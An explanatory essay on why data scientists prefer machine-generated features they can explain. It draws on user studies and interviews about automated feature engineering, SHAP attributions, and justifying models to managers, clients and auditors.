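# Why practitioners want machine-generated features they can explain: justification to stakeholders and perceived reliability

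## What machine-generated features are and who has to accept them

A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from known quantities called features, such as the borrower's income and past debts. Raw data are seldom in a form that suits a model, so practitioners (the data scientists and machine-learning engineers who build models) first combine, rescale and summarise the columns. This work is called feature engineering, and since the mid-2010s software has been able to do much of it.

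Practitioners often discard a machine-generated feature that they cannot explain, even if it makes the model more accurate. They say that they will have to justify the model to a manager, a client or somebody else with a say in it, and that a feature they understand seems more reliable.

### From two columns to hundreds

Suppose a clinic has the height and weight of three patients and wants to predict who will develop diabetes. The first two columns of numbers below are the raw data (invented for this example), and the other three are features that a person or a program could derive from them.

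| Patient | Height (in) | Weight (lb) | Body mass index | Square root of height | Weight minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 140 | 24.0 | 8.00 | −40 |
| B | 70 | 180 | 25.8 | 8.37 | 0 |
| C | 68 | 220 | 33.4 | 8.25 | +40 |

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge*, use these same three derived features to contrast human and machine suggestions. A person would propose body mass index, which is 703 times the weight in pounds divided by the square of the height in inches. Thinking of it takes some knowledge of bodies, such as that 180 pounds means something different on a short person than on a tall one. Software without that knowledge applies operations from a list, such as taking a root or subtracting an average, to any column of numbers. The results can be useful even though nobody at the clinic thinks about height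 in square roots. For example, a model that can only fit straight lines may do better with the square root of height if the outcome levels off among taller people.

Lists of operations produce more features when the data sit in several linked tables. *Deep Feature Synthesis* (Kanter and Veeramachaneni, 2015) introduced a method that stacks one operation on another across such tables, and the open-source library Featuretools implements it. The worked example in Featuretools' *Deep Feature Synthesis* documentation uses a mock shop with 5 customers, 35 sessions (visits to its site) and 500 transactions. Each transaction belongs to a session, and each session to a customer.

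The algorithm first applies SUM to the transaction amounts within each session. One of customer 1's sessions totals 1,613.93. The algorithm then applies MEAN to the totals of that customer's eight sessions and gets 1,128.20, the average amount the customer spends per visit. The feature's name, MEAN(sessions.SUM(transactions.amount)), shows these steps in order from the inside out. The feature has a depth of 2 because it stacks two operations.

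That feature is easy to explain. Reversing its two operations gives SUM(sessions.MEAN(transactions.amount)), which averages the purchases within each visit and then adds up the averages. For customer 1 it is 582.19. The arithmetic is exact, but shopkeepers have no name for this quantity. It rises when a customer visits more often and also when the typical purchase gets larger, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which has happened. The same run, with just five operations, produces 15 new features for each customer. One of them, the hour of the customer's birthday, is zero for everybody because the shop records dates of birth without times.

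The number of features multiplies with each level of summarising. Applying five summarising operations to ten numeric columns produces 50 features per session. Applying the same five to those 50 produces 250 per customer, and a third level would produce 1,250. Zhu and colleagues note that some algorithms generate hundreds of features in a couple of minutes from a dataset that would take a practitioner a couple of days to work through.

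### Features from time series

Sensor readings, heartbeats and mouse clicks come as time series, which are long sequences of values in order. Christ, Kempa-Liehr and Feindt (2016), in *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications*, describe the method behind TSFRESH, a Python library that reduces each series to a row of single numbers, such as the maximum and the count of peaks. TSFRESH's *Overview on extracted features* lists simple features such as the mean and the median, and more complex ones such as sample entropy and a "Mexican hat" wavelet transform. According to *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025), the library combines 63 methods, many of them at several settings, into as many as 800 features for one series. A machine with twenty sensors therefore gets twenty times as many features as a machine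 with one.

Tang and Bosch give an example in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*. To produce a feature for predicting how a student will do, TSFRESH can split the record of the student's mouse clicks into blocks of five actions, average the clicks in each block, fit a straight line through the averages and keep the line's correlation coefficient. A value near 1 means that clicking rose steadily and a value near −1 means that it fell steadily, but the coefficient does not measure how steep the rise or fall was.

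TSFRESH can also filter its own output. It tests each feature statistically and keeps those that pass, with a correction that limits the expected share of irrelevant features among those kept (Christ and colleagues set the limit at 10% in their experiments). A feature counts as relevant if it and the outcome are not statistically independent, whether or not anyone can make sense of it. The filter does not remove near-duplicates, so the mean and the median of a series tend to be kept or dropped together. Filtering also does not always improve accuracy. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of methods for classifying time series, cites an earlier comparison in which the most effective TSFRESH pipeline skipped the filter and used every feature.

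Language models now write features too. They take a description of the data and the outcome and write code for a new column. They can draw on general knowledge of a field, as a person does when coming up with body mass index, and can supply a one-sentence explanation with the code.

### What SHAP can and cannot add

A practitioner might hope to explain an obscure feature afterwards. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the usual tool, SHAP, which gives each feature a contribution to a single prediction. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction.

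For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Imagine that the shop lets customers pay later and uses a linear model to score the risk of a missed payment from 0 to 100. The average score is 20, and one customer's explanation looks like this:

| Feature | Customer's value | Average value | Weight | Contribution |
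|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | 3 | 1 | 6 | +12 |
| Years since opening the account | 2 | 4 | −2 | +4 |
| SUM(sessions.MEAN(transactions.amount)) | 650 | 530 | 0.05 | +6 |

The score is 20 + 12 + 4 + 6 = 42. In more complicated models, a feature's effect can depend on which other features the calculation has already included, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order. If the third feature added 9 points when it came before late payments and 3 points when it came after, its SHAP value would be 6, because each case covers three of the six possible orders.

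A person who handles credit can understand the first two rows, and can look up the late payments and check the date of the account. The third row is just as correct but close to useless to them, and the calculation would be the same if the label were "x3". Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) write in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that explanations describe a model in terms of its features, so "models are only as interpretable as their features". The course notes in MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* illustrate this with two models of Californian house prices that both account for about 85% of the variation in prices. One uses automatically engineered features and the other uses the original columns. Only the second produces a chart of important features that a newcomer can easily reason about.

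A better label, such as "typical purchase per visit, added up over all visits", would help. But the contributions are less reliable than their precise values suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of SHAP and related methods, argues that no such method is free of assumptions. One assumption concerns what it means for a feature to be "absent" from the calculation. Two standard definitions give the same contributions if the features are independent, but different ones otherwise. Machine-generated features are rarely independent, because the software builds many of them from the same few columns. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

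### The people a feature has to get past

Suppose the shop's practitioner keeps the sum of session averages because the model predicts missed payments better with it. No one is better placed to examine the feature than the practitioner, who can read the code, plot the values, and retrain the model without the column to see how much accuracy falls. The practitioner can also drop it more easily than anyone else, since no one else has seen it yet and there are hundreds of other features to choose from.

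The manager who approves the model, or the client who pays for it, usually sees a presentation, not the code. They can ask why the shop should refuse credit because of this feature, and if they dislike the answer, they can send the model back or shelve it. A practitioner who expects that question has a reason to remove the feature before the meeting, whatever they think of it. Zytek and colleagues leave managers and clients out of their list of five kinds of people who use explanations, which is a little surprising given how much can depend on their approval.

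Then there is the decision maker, in this case the credit officer who reads the score and decides the application. Decision makers in most fields have no training in machine learning, but they can reasonably ask for something to compare with what they already know about the case. If they do not get it, they can ignore the score, which makes even an accurate model useless.

The customer whom the shop turns down may never see the model. Zytek and colleagues call such people "impacted users" and note that they rarely have expertise in machine learning and often have none in the field where the model is used. They may still want to understand the decision or challenge it. How much of an explanation they can demand depends on the law and the company's complaints procedure. A useful reason would be one they could check against their own records and perhaps act on. Being told that their sum of session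 averages was 120 above the norm would not help them much with either.

How much this matters depends on how badly a mistake would harm someone who cannot easily avoid or reverse it. If the shop's model picks the wrong product to advertise, the customer scrolls past. In a high-stakes setting, a similar model might mislead a surgeon about likely complications or a social worker about a child's safety. The harm may then be permanent, and it falls on a person who had no part in choosing the features. Some mistakes in high-stakes settings are also hard to discover. If a lender rejects an applicant who would have repaid, there is no record that the applicant was a good risk.

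### Three questions in one

People who ask for an explanation of a feature may want to know what it measures, how the software computes it, or why it should predict the outcome. "Explainable" can refer to any of these, and a feature may be easy to explain in one sense but not another. Body mass index is easy to explain in all three senses because it measures weight relative to height, its formula is short, and doctors can say why excess body fat should be related to diabetes. The square root of height is no harder to compute or describe, but there is no medical reason to use it instead of height. It is hard even to say what the sum of session averages measures.

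Software can show how a feature is computed with little extra effort from the user. Featuretools can draw a feature's lineage as a graph and generate an English description of it. The description helps explain what the feature measures, though it may only restate the computation in more words.

The data alone cannot establish why the feature should predict the outcome. A feature passes the TSFRESH filter if it varies with the outcome for any reason, including one that will no longer hold next year. SHAP does not show why either. The +6 in the table describes how the model used the feature for one customer, and it would be +6 even if the link between spending and missed payments were a coincidence in last year's data. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading such contributions as causes, since that would require assumptions about where the data came from that researchers rarely state.

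### Seeming reliable and being reliable

The practitioners' second reason was that features they understand seem more reliable. Perceived reliability is how dependable a person believes a feature or model to be, and researchers can measure it by asking. Asking can't establish actual reliability, which is how well the feature or model performs on new data and under changed conditions.

Arguably, the two go together. MIT's course notes hold that interpretable features make a model less likely to pick up spurious correlations, because people know the information to be relevant. Knowing how a feature works can also expose a weakness before it does damage. For example, suppose the clinic's software recalculates the group mean wherever it runs. Anyone who has read the formula for "weight minus group mean" in the clinic's table can see that a patient's value will then depend on the clinic. At a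 second clinic, where patients average 200 pounds instead of 180, patient A's value would move from −40 to −60 with no change in weight, while body mass index would stay at 24.0.

Still, ease of understanding is by itself poor evidence that a feature is reliable. The maximum and the median of a series are about equally easy to explain, but Christ and colleagues point out that outliers hardly affect the median, while the maximum is inherently fragile because one faulty sensor reading can set it. A practitioner who considered only how easy the two are to understand would have no reason to choose one over the other.

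Tang and Bosch use the term trust calibration for the fit between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People who trust a system too much accept wrong outputs, which is over-reliance, while people who trust it too little reject correct ones, which is under-reliance. An example of under-reliance is a practitioner deleting an obscure feature that would have remained predictive for next year's customers.

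## Fourteen practitioners choose between human and AI features

Zhu and colleagues watched 14 practitioners choose features for a model and asked them to explain their choices. Labels showed which features came from people and which came from software. Several practitioners said they preferred features they could explain, because they could justify them to stakeholders and because such features seemed more reliable to them.

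### The task

The practitioners had to predict how many medals each country would win at the Olympic Games. They worked in a Jupyter notebook, a document for writing code, running it and seeing the results in one place. The researchers had already set up a working model in it, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The practitioners only had to tick some features, run the model, and look at its score and how much each feature contributed. They could repeat this as often as they liked and also write their own features.

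The notebook offered 99 features in random order. People had made ten of them. To find these ten, two of the researchers went through notebooks about the same Olympic data that users had posted on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. From the 5% of notebooks with the most votes, they kept the features whose creators had justified them and explained in detail how they made them. The other 89 came from Deep Feature Synthesis, which stacks operations such as SUM and MEAN. The researchers first added 23 columns from outside sources, including population and economic output per person, to give the method more data to combine.

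For each feature, participants saw a formula, the columns it used, a short description and an icon under the heading "Creator", which showed whether a person or AI had made it. They could also filter the list to see only human or only AI features. The researchers did not explain in detail how the features had been collected, to avoid biasing participants.

Eight of the participants worked in industry, on subjects ranging from storm prediction to medical images. The other six were doctoral candidates in AI. Zhu and colleagues recruited all fourteen through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and paid each of them $20. On average, participants spent 46 minutes thinking aloud while doing the task over a video call, and another 23 minutes in an interview. They also filled in a questionnaire.

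### What they kept

Thirteen of the 14 practitioners ended up with both human and AI features, but this mix need not have been deliberate. They kept 12 or 13 features on average, and a random choice of 12 from the 99 would include at least one of each kind about three times in four.

Participants' comments about the "Creator" label are more informative. Four of them (P1, P5, P6 and P11 in the paper's numbering) treated it as critical because they trusted features from people more. P6 believed that these people were experts who had probably researched the subject in depth, though P6 had little evidence beyond an icon. Seven others used the label to organise their work. P3, for example, tested the human and AI features separately to see what each group added. The remaining three (P12, P13 and P14) ignored it. P14 said, "I do not discriminate between AI features and human features", as long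 as they were easy to understand.

All 14 read the formulas and descriptions, and chose mainly by what the features meant. Some looked for features that agreed with what they already knew. P2, for example, liked to take the maximum of the athletes' heights and weights but the minimum of their ages. P1, P5, P10 and P11 started with human features and then added AI ones to see if the score went up. P1 thought AI features might fill "blind spots" by covering things a person would not think of. The final selections give this some support, since people who kept a larger share of AI features tended to cover more of the original columns (a correlation of 0.52). With only 14 people, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

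Participants from industry kept 9.6 features on average, compared with 16.3 for the doctoral candidates. The numbers varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be due to chance. P9, who had seven years of work experience, found that only a few features made much difference to accuracy. P11, a machine-learning engineer, treated the AI features as a group because "it is hard to explain a single AI feature".

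Ten of the 14 participants had trouble with the definitions and descriptions of the AI features. They complained that the descriptions were "templated" and wanted "human-like" ones. Some participants discarded well-performing AI features because they could not understand them.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many features this happened to or how much accuracy was lost, but in this task the loss was probably small. Participants tried about eight combinations on average, and their final scores lay between 0.780 and 0.871, mostly close to the average of 0.821. P2 and P5 tried more than ten combinations and found that the score hardly changed. The 89 AI features drew on only 32 columns, so when a participant dropped one, another could often supply much of the same information. A task in which an obscure feature contained information that no other feature had would be a harder test of practitioners'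 priorities.

### How they rated the two kinds of feature

In the questionnaire, participants rated human and AI features separately from 1 to 7. They rated human features higher for explainability (t = 5.89), trust (t = 3.61) and expected performance (t = 2.218). A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance. In a study of this size, a t value a little above 2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

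Zhu and colleagues write that they used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, because the ratings did not follow a bell curve. However, they report t values with 26 degrees of freedom, which is the number for two separate groups of 14 people. The Mann-Whitney test also assumes separate groups, but in this study the same 14 people rated both kinds of feature. A paired test would subtract each person's rating of AI features from their rating of human features, then check whether the 14 differences average out to zero.

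How much this matters depends on how the two ratings are correlated. A paired test would give larger t values than the paper reports if people who rated human features highly also rated AI features highly, and smaller ones if they tended to rate AI features low. The table shows the paired t values for three possible correlations, assuming that both ratings vary equally from person to person. A t value would have to exceed 2.16 to be significant.

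| Rating | Reported t | Paired t, correlation +0.5 | Paired t, correlation −0.5 | Paired t, correlation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 5.89 | 8.33 | 4.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust | 3.61 | 5.11 | 2.95 | 2.55 |
| Expected performance | 2.218 | 3.14 | 1.81 | 1.57 |

Participants found the human features easier to explain and trusted them more, and both differences are significant even in the worst case. It is much less certain that they expected the human features to perform better, since a correlation of −0.06 would be enough to bring that difference below the significance threshold.

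### Creator or clarity?

The researchers picked the human features partly for their good explanations, but extracted the descriptions of the AI features automatically with the Featuretools library. Anyone who preferred clear descriptions would therefore have preferred the human features even without the icons, so the participants' choices don't show that they trusted those features because people had made them.

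Featuretools' *Generating Feature Descriptions* shows how clumsy automatic descriptions can get. One feature of the documentation's mock shop finds the product a customer bought most often in each visit, then the product that ranked first in the most visits. A person might call this "the customer's usual top purchase". The automatic description begins "The most frequently occurring value of the most frequently occurring value of" and continues for another 22 words, including table and column names.

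The feature itself is not hard to understand, and users can improve the wording, but somebody has to describe the underlying column first. For example, if somebody describes the column "join_date" as "the date the customer joined", the software can describe a feature built on it as "The hour value of the date the customer joined".

Some of the study's descriptions may have been better. Zhu and colleagues give the example "The average medals won by each country over the period", which reads much more naturally. However, it doesn't mention that the formula adds up medals before averaging the totals, so even a readable description may not tell practitioners exactly what they are choosing.

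The AI features also had more complex formulas and outnumbered the human ones by almost nine to one. P8 felt "a bit overwhelmed" by more than 20 of them. Any of these differences could have lowered the ratings.

A better test would vary the label and the content independently. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, did this with answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and others by GPT-4, a language model. The researchers asked GPT-4 to roughly match the length of the professionals' answers, and two researchers checked its answers for format, relevance and harmful content. Each of the 142 survey participants read answers from only one source, but some of those answers were labeled as coming from a human professional and others as coming from an AI. Participants did not know that a label could be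 false.

People trusted the model's answers more than the professionals'. They also trusted answers labeled as human more than those labeled as AI, whoever had written them. A smaller laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. If every label had been true, the two effects would have worked against each other, and the researchers might have seen little difference in trust between human and AI answers.

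Members of the public reading health advice differ from practitioners, who can run the model and see what a feature does. Still, the result makes it plausible that the "Creator" icon affected trust by itself. Researchers could test this by having the same person describe all 99 features and assigning the icons at random.

Participants' remarks do not settle whether a feature's creator or its clarity mattered more. P14 was indifferent to the creator, which suggests that clarity mattered more. P6 cared about the creator, but partly because the label seemed to explain why a feature existed. P6 thought the human features might perform better "as I know why they were generated", so the label and the explanation are hard to separate in P6's case.

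### The two reasons

Five participants (P1, P9, P11, P12 and P14) said they preferred explainable features because they may have to explain what a feature means to stakeholders at work, such as customers or collaborators. They also regarded these features as more reliable and trustworthy.

P1 was the most explicit about stakeholders. P1 chose features that "I can interpret or, at the very least, understand", and called it "my responsibility to justify the model and feature selection to product managers" and other stakeholders, to convince them to adopt P1's solution. Justification in this sense is a kind of persuasion, and it can win over a product manager without showing that the feature will work next year.

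Zhu and colleagues do not say which of the five gave which reason, so we can't tell which reason was more common. Four of the eight industry participants gave such reasons, compared with one of the six doctoral candidates. We would expect this difference if practitioners learn the need for explanations from dealing with clients and managers, but the evidence is very thin. The remark about product managers came from the doctoral candidate, P1, whom the paper lists with one year of work experience.

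Participants wanted explainable features even though the task had no product manager and nobody was going to act on the medal predictions or turn them down. They may have brought a habit from work, or they may have believed that explainable features were more reliable. They may also have wanted to look sensible in front of the researchers, who had asked them to give reasons for their choices.

The study recorded what participants believed about the features' reliability. The notebook showed them how a feature affected the score on the Olympic data, but the researchers did not test whether human or AI features would better predict later Games. P6 may have been right to trust the human features, or may have assumed they would predict well because they had a good explanation.

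### Does the preference depend on an audience?

P12 had four years of work experience and built credit scores, perhaps the most obvious professional reason any participant had to want explainable features. Yet P12 was the only one who chose nothing but AI features. P12 found them inspiring, spent the whole session exploring them, and said they could sometimes be "more creative than humans' features".

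In the interview, P12 said that AI features were useful for quick prototypes and for getting to know a dataset. But P12 preferred human features "when it comes to interpreting and persuading others", even if this meant slightly lower performance.

If P12 had thought understandable features were more reliable, P12 would probably have chosen them in the Olympic task too, where the aim was a good score. P12 seems to have wanted them mainly for other people's benefit. On this reading, the preference depends on having an audience, and a practitioner working alone might use features that they would remove before a meeting.

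P12 did not get to the human features before the session ended, so the final selection may reflect a lack of time more than a preference. The remark about persuading others described what P12 would do at work, which the researchers did not observe. P12 might also want clearer features for lending even if no one asked about them, because a wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a loan, while a wrong medal prediction harms no one.

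An experiment could test this by giving practitioners the same features and telling only half of them that they will have to defend their choice. Hunsicker, König and Langer ran a similar experiment with whole AI systems in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. Their 468 online participants imagined choosing a system for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate and not transparent. Half of the participants read that they alone were responsible and would have to justify their choice. The others read that their choice would only contribute to the final decision and that they would not have to justify it.

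Participants who had to justify themselves did not move towards the 75% system, which we would expect them to do if having an audience makes people want transparency. If anything, they moved towards accuracy, and their odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.45 times those of the other group. This effect appeared or disappeared depending on whether the researchers included people who had missed the instruction about justification, so Hunsicker and colleagues did not interpret it.

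One possible explanation is that accuracy is itself a good justification, since many managers would accept "It is right 95 times out of 100" as an answer. Participants also had to justify only their choice of system, not its later decisions about particular people. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected accountability to favour transparency, but they came to think this made sense only for people who would have to explain those decisions. P12's work is closer to that situation, because a colleague or client can ask why a particular borrower got a low score.

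The field of use made a clearer difference. The odds of choosing a more accurate and less transparent system were almost twice as high in medicine as in credit scoring. So P12 may work in a field where people are relatively willing to give up accuracy for an explanation. But the participants were mostly members of the public who spent about seven minutes on the study, and practitioners with a real client may choose differently.

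People who decide on loans do not always want explanations. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This effect faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

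A practitioner whose audience cares only about repayment might therefore have little reason to prefer explainable features, and perhaps a reason to avoid them. P1's product managers evidently do want explanations, since P1 expects explanations to convince them.

### What participants asked for

Zhu and colleagues also asked participants how to improve the tool. The main requests were these:

| Request | Participants |
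|---|---|
| The reasons behind an AI feature and how the software generated it, with a score to guide the search | P6 and P11 asked for the score |
| Other people's use of the feature and their comments on it | P1, P5, P6, P11, P12, P13 |
| The creator's background, experience and motives | P6, P12 |
| AI features next to a human feature that uses the same columns | P5, P13, P14 |
| Groups of similar features, to make duplicates easier to spot | P1, P5, P9, P14 |
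| A map of the correlations between human and AI features | P6, P11, P14 |
| Different suggestions at different stages of a project | P2, P12 |
| Fewer AI features to look through | P4, P7, P8 and P12 found the number overwhelming |

Placing AI features next to human ones could help practitioners justify their choices. For example, a person might suggest "medals won at the last Games" and the software might suggest a complicated average of medals over several Games. The practitioner can then see what the average adds and present it to a manager as a refinement of something familiar. If it adds nothing, the practitioner can leave it out without losing accuracy.

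A history of use is harder to judge. "Forty other teams kept this feature" is easy to repeat in a meeting, but it is evidence of reliability only if some of those teams tested the feature properly rather than keeping it because others had. P12's interest in creators' backgrounds is a bit surprising, since P12 ignored the "Creator" label when choosing. Perhaps P12 was thinking of the people who would need persuading.

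Zhu and colleagues report no requests for a test of how well a feature holds up on new data. The closest is the score that P6 and P11 wanted, but its usefulness would depend on how the software calculated it. The omission is striking because these practitioners say they want reliable features, though the interviewers had asked about the tool's usability and not about reliability.

Zhu and colleagues see drawbacks in giving users everything they ask for. Too much background information could overwhelm them, so the researchers suggest showing some of it only on demand. They also advise designers to consider carefully whether to show if a human or an AI created each feature, because users who believe strongly in one kind may not give the other a fair chance. They describe their study as formative, meant to guide design rather than measure how well the tool works, and call for controlled experiments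 on the creator label.

*Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) later described a more technical way to meet the request for fewer suggestions. A language model proposes new features in rounds, and a separate model estimates how much each would improve the predictions and how uncertain that estimate is. The software picks the feature with the highest plausible gain and asks the practitioner to compare it with an alternative only if the answer could be worth the effort.

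Suppose that feature A is expected to improve the score by 1.5 to 2.5 points and feature B by 0.7 to 1.3 (the numbers are invented). B's best case is below A's worst, so there is no point in asking anyone to compare them. If feature C has a range of 0.7 to 2.3, the software would still rank A higher, but C could be better by as much as 0.8 points (2.3 minus 1.5), and a practitioner who knows the field might be able to tell whether it is.

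In a user study, Li and colleagues found that the method improved the results of feature engineering and reduced mental effort, which P8 would presumably have welcomed. But in each comparison, practitioners choose the more promising feature, not the one they could explain to a product manager. They have fewer features to look at, but may find the winning one just as hard to justify.

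## Data scientists who must convince clients and managers

Wang, Weisz and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, interviewed 20 IBM data scientists whose models, unlike those in the medal study, were for real organisations. Eleven of the 20 worked in healthcare. About a quarter were consultants to other companies, working in teams of two or three on projects that often lasted 6 or 12 weeks.

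The researchers showed the data scientists a demonstration of AutoAI, software that engineers features, tries different models and ranks the results. Only five of them had used similar software before. The interviews were mostly about whole models, but what people said about explaining a model usually applies to its features too.

### What clients accept

I6, one of the paper's 20 interviewees, had trouble selling deep learning because "unless we can clearly explain what it means, clients will never buy it". I12 liked AutoAI but expected to struggle to translate its results for business people, having seen vice-presidents at other companies who did not trust machine learning at all.

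I18, a consultant, said that random forests generally perform much better than logistic regression, but that logistic regression gives a coefficient for each feature, which helps clients see what matters. When time is short and the client is new to the field, a consultant may choose the model that is easier to read. Simple models also suited I18's clients because they rarely had enough data for deep learning and were often more interested in seeing how data scientists work than in the model itself.

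In I9's part of healthcare, teams usually build a model that researchers have already published. They would do so even if their own model were better, and I9 said hospitals would prefer the published one. The citation takes the place of an explanation, which makes some sense because domain experts and peer reviewers have examined the published model. Neither the team's own model nor a newly generated feature has had that outside review. I13 wanted AutoAI to make up for this by citing research to support its choices.

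I13 also found that people said they trusted the model after hearing one customer's story. The example was a 25-year-old who runs in the same park every month, has not missed a run for five years, and therefore buys more shoes.

The story about the runner is weak evidence about the model, even if it is true. A model that is right for only 60 customers in 100 still leaves the presenter 60 correct predictions to choose from, and the presenter needs only one. The story also explains why a runner would buy shoes, but the model may have given her a high score for another reason, such as her postcode.

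I10 said that trust in AutoAI would depend on "just accuracy of the results". But in clinical work, I10 prioritized models so simple that a doctor could perhaps do the calculation in their head. Like P12 in the medal study, I10 seems to want explainable models mainly for other people. I11 had tried AutoAI on a problem that the team had already solved, and AutoAI's model scored better than the team's. The team then recoded its original model to follow AutoAI's recommendation, which let it use the improvement in code it had written itself.

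Wang and colleagues spoke to data scientists but not their clients, so we only know what the data scientists believed clients wanted. Some clients might accept features that are harder to explain than those the data scientists dare to offer.

### Persuading colleagues

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found the same pressure when they interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 other companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate results to others, so their sample can't show how common the pressure is.

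The main finding from the interviews was that people in an organisation work out interpretability together, and that it is not just a property of the model. "Model builders" design and test the model. "Model breakers", such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it. "Model consumers" use its output. Many interviewees said that persuading others to trust a model often came before their other reasons for explaining it.

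One data scientist in banking had worked for years to win the trust of internal audit, a group that included legal and compliance staff. He gave them plots and other material to take to their own superiors. As they grew more comfortable, his team gained more freedom to choose model types. By then, the auditors probably trusted the team as much as any particular explanation. A team with that kind of trust may be able to get an obscure feature approved when a new team could not.

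Much of the persuading happens before a model exists. Interviewees in finance stressed the value of asking business analysts early which variables should matter for evaluating credit. A feature that comes out of such a conversation already has a supporter on the client's side. When software generates hundreds of features without that conversation, the practitioner has to find a supporter for each feature worth keeping.

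Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The most common difficulty, reported by ten of the 14, was explaining their systems to people without technical training. Seven said that explainability can reduce accuracy. A data scientist in the car industry warned that features nobody can explain may cause problems for a model, but also said that "better explainability leads to poor results". The study recorded these impressions but did not measure any loss of accuracy.

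Nine of the 14 mentioned another drawback, that an explanation can threaten security or privacy. For example, an insurer that explains why a claim looks fraudulent may show other people how to avoid detection. A practitioner there has a reason to keep some features obscure to customers, but not to the insurer's managers.

### More trust in the same models

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested what kind of information raises trust. Twenty students with some experience of machine learning each looked at two packets of screenshots from IBM's AutoAI, which had built four models for deciding on loan applications. Both packets showed the same models and performance figures, but one packet also contained either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had searched for new features.

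| | Basic packet | Packet with a chart or diagram added |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Average understanding (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Students willing to deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The additions did not make any model more accurate, but five times as many students were willing to use one. Nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would deploy a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The diagram's effect is still notable because it showed how the search went, not what any feature meant.

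Charts of the data can reveal problems, so the students could reasonably feel reassured if they saw none. But the researchers did not include a faulty model, so we don't know whether the extra information would have helped the students reject one.

Afterwards, the students sorted 27 cards by how important each piece of information was for trust. The two cards about the models' performance came first, and the meaning of the original columns came fourth. The effect of the engineered features came 12th, but how the software had engineered them came only 25th. This lack of interest struck Drozdal and colleagues. One explanation is that students don't have to face a client. Another is that people are poor judges of what persuades them, since the diagram about feature engineering had just persuaded nine students out of ten.

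### When AI agents do the analysis

These interviews and experiments all predate AI agents that can do most of an analysis by themselves. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of 45 such systems, divides the work into six stages that include feature engineering and explanation. It concludes that most of the agents lack explicit mechanisms for trust and safety, which leaves their users to reassure people themselves.

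For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in eight countries in the autumn of 2025. The interviewees make data visualisations and now use language models for much of the work. Ten shared a model's output only after changing or checking it, four used it only internally, and four shared it openly. To check results, eight looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points, five checked summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum, and only one asked the model for an explanation.

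These practitioners evidently still feel responsible for what they hand over, but they rely more on checking the output against the data than on explanations. A chart is easier to check this way than a predictive feature, because the data needed to check the feature may not exist yet. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) reports similar habits among data workers, who put considerable effort into restructuring and annotating summaries written by a language model.

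Some workers have less control than P1, who could drop a feature before meeting the product managers. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study in healthcare, finance and management, describes jobs in which an AI system made consequential decisions. Workers no longer made these decisions themselves, but they had to explain them and remained accountable for the outcomes.

Managers' attitudes may have shifted more. I12 worried about executives who distrusted machine learning. But Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* cites a report by Dataiku, which sells data science software, in which 68% of data leaders said executives overestimate AI's accuracy. If they are right, practitioners will sometimes have to talk a manager out of using a model, and an explanation that merely sounds good would do harm in those cases.

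### What a justification is for

People who justify a feature may be trying to win approval, settle who is responsible, let an expert catch errors, or teach the client. Only some of these aims require the explanation to be true rather than just persuasive.

The shop from earlier scores the risk of missed payments using the sum of session averages. If the practitioner tells everybody that this feature measures total spending, the explanation will sound right but be false. A customer who buys one $50 item on each of ten visits gets a value of 500, while a customer who buys the same ten items in a single visit gets 50, although both have spent $500.

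| Aim | What happens with the false explanation |
|---|---|
| Winning approval | The manager finds the feature sensible and approves the model |
| Settling responsibility | The file shows who approved the feature, but gives the wrong reason for the scores |
| Catching errors | The credit officer checks the customer's spending and does not think of asking about visits |
| Teaching the client | The shop's analysts use the feature as a measure of spending in their next project |

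Approval is the only one of the four that the practitioner gets in full. I13's story and the students' response to a diagram suggest that it can take very little to win approval. A few of Hong and colleagues' interviewees implied that the mere presence of an explanation comforted people, as a sign of "due diligence". If approval is meant to keep bad models out, granting it this easily leaves the manager worse off.

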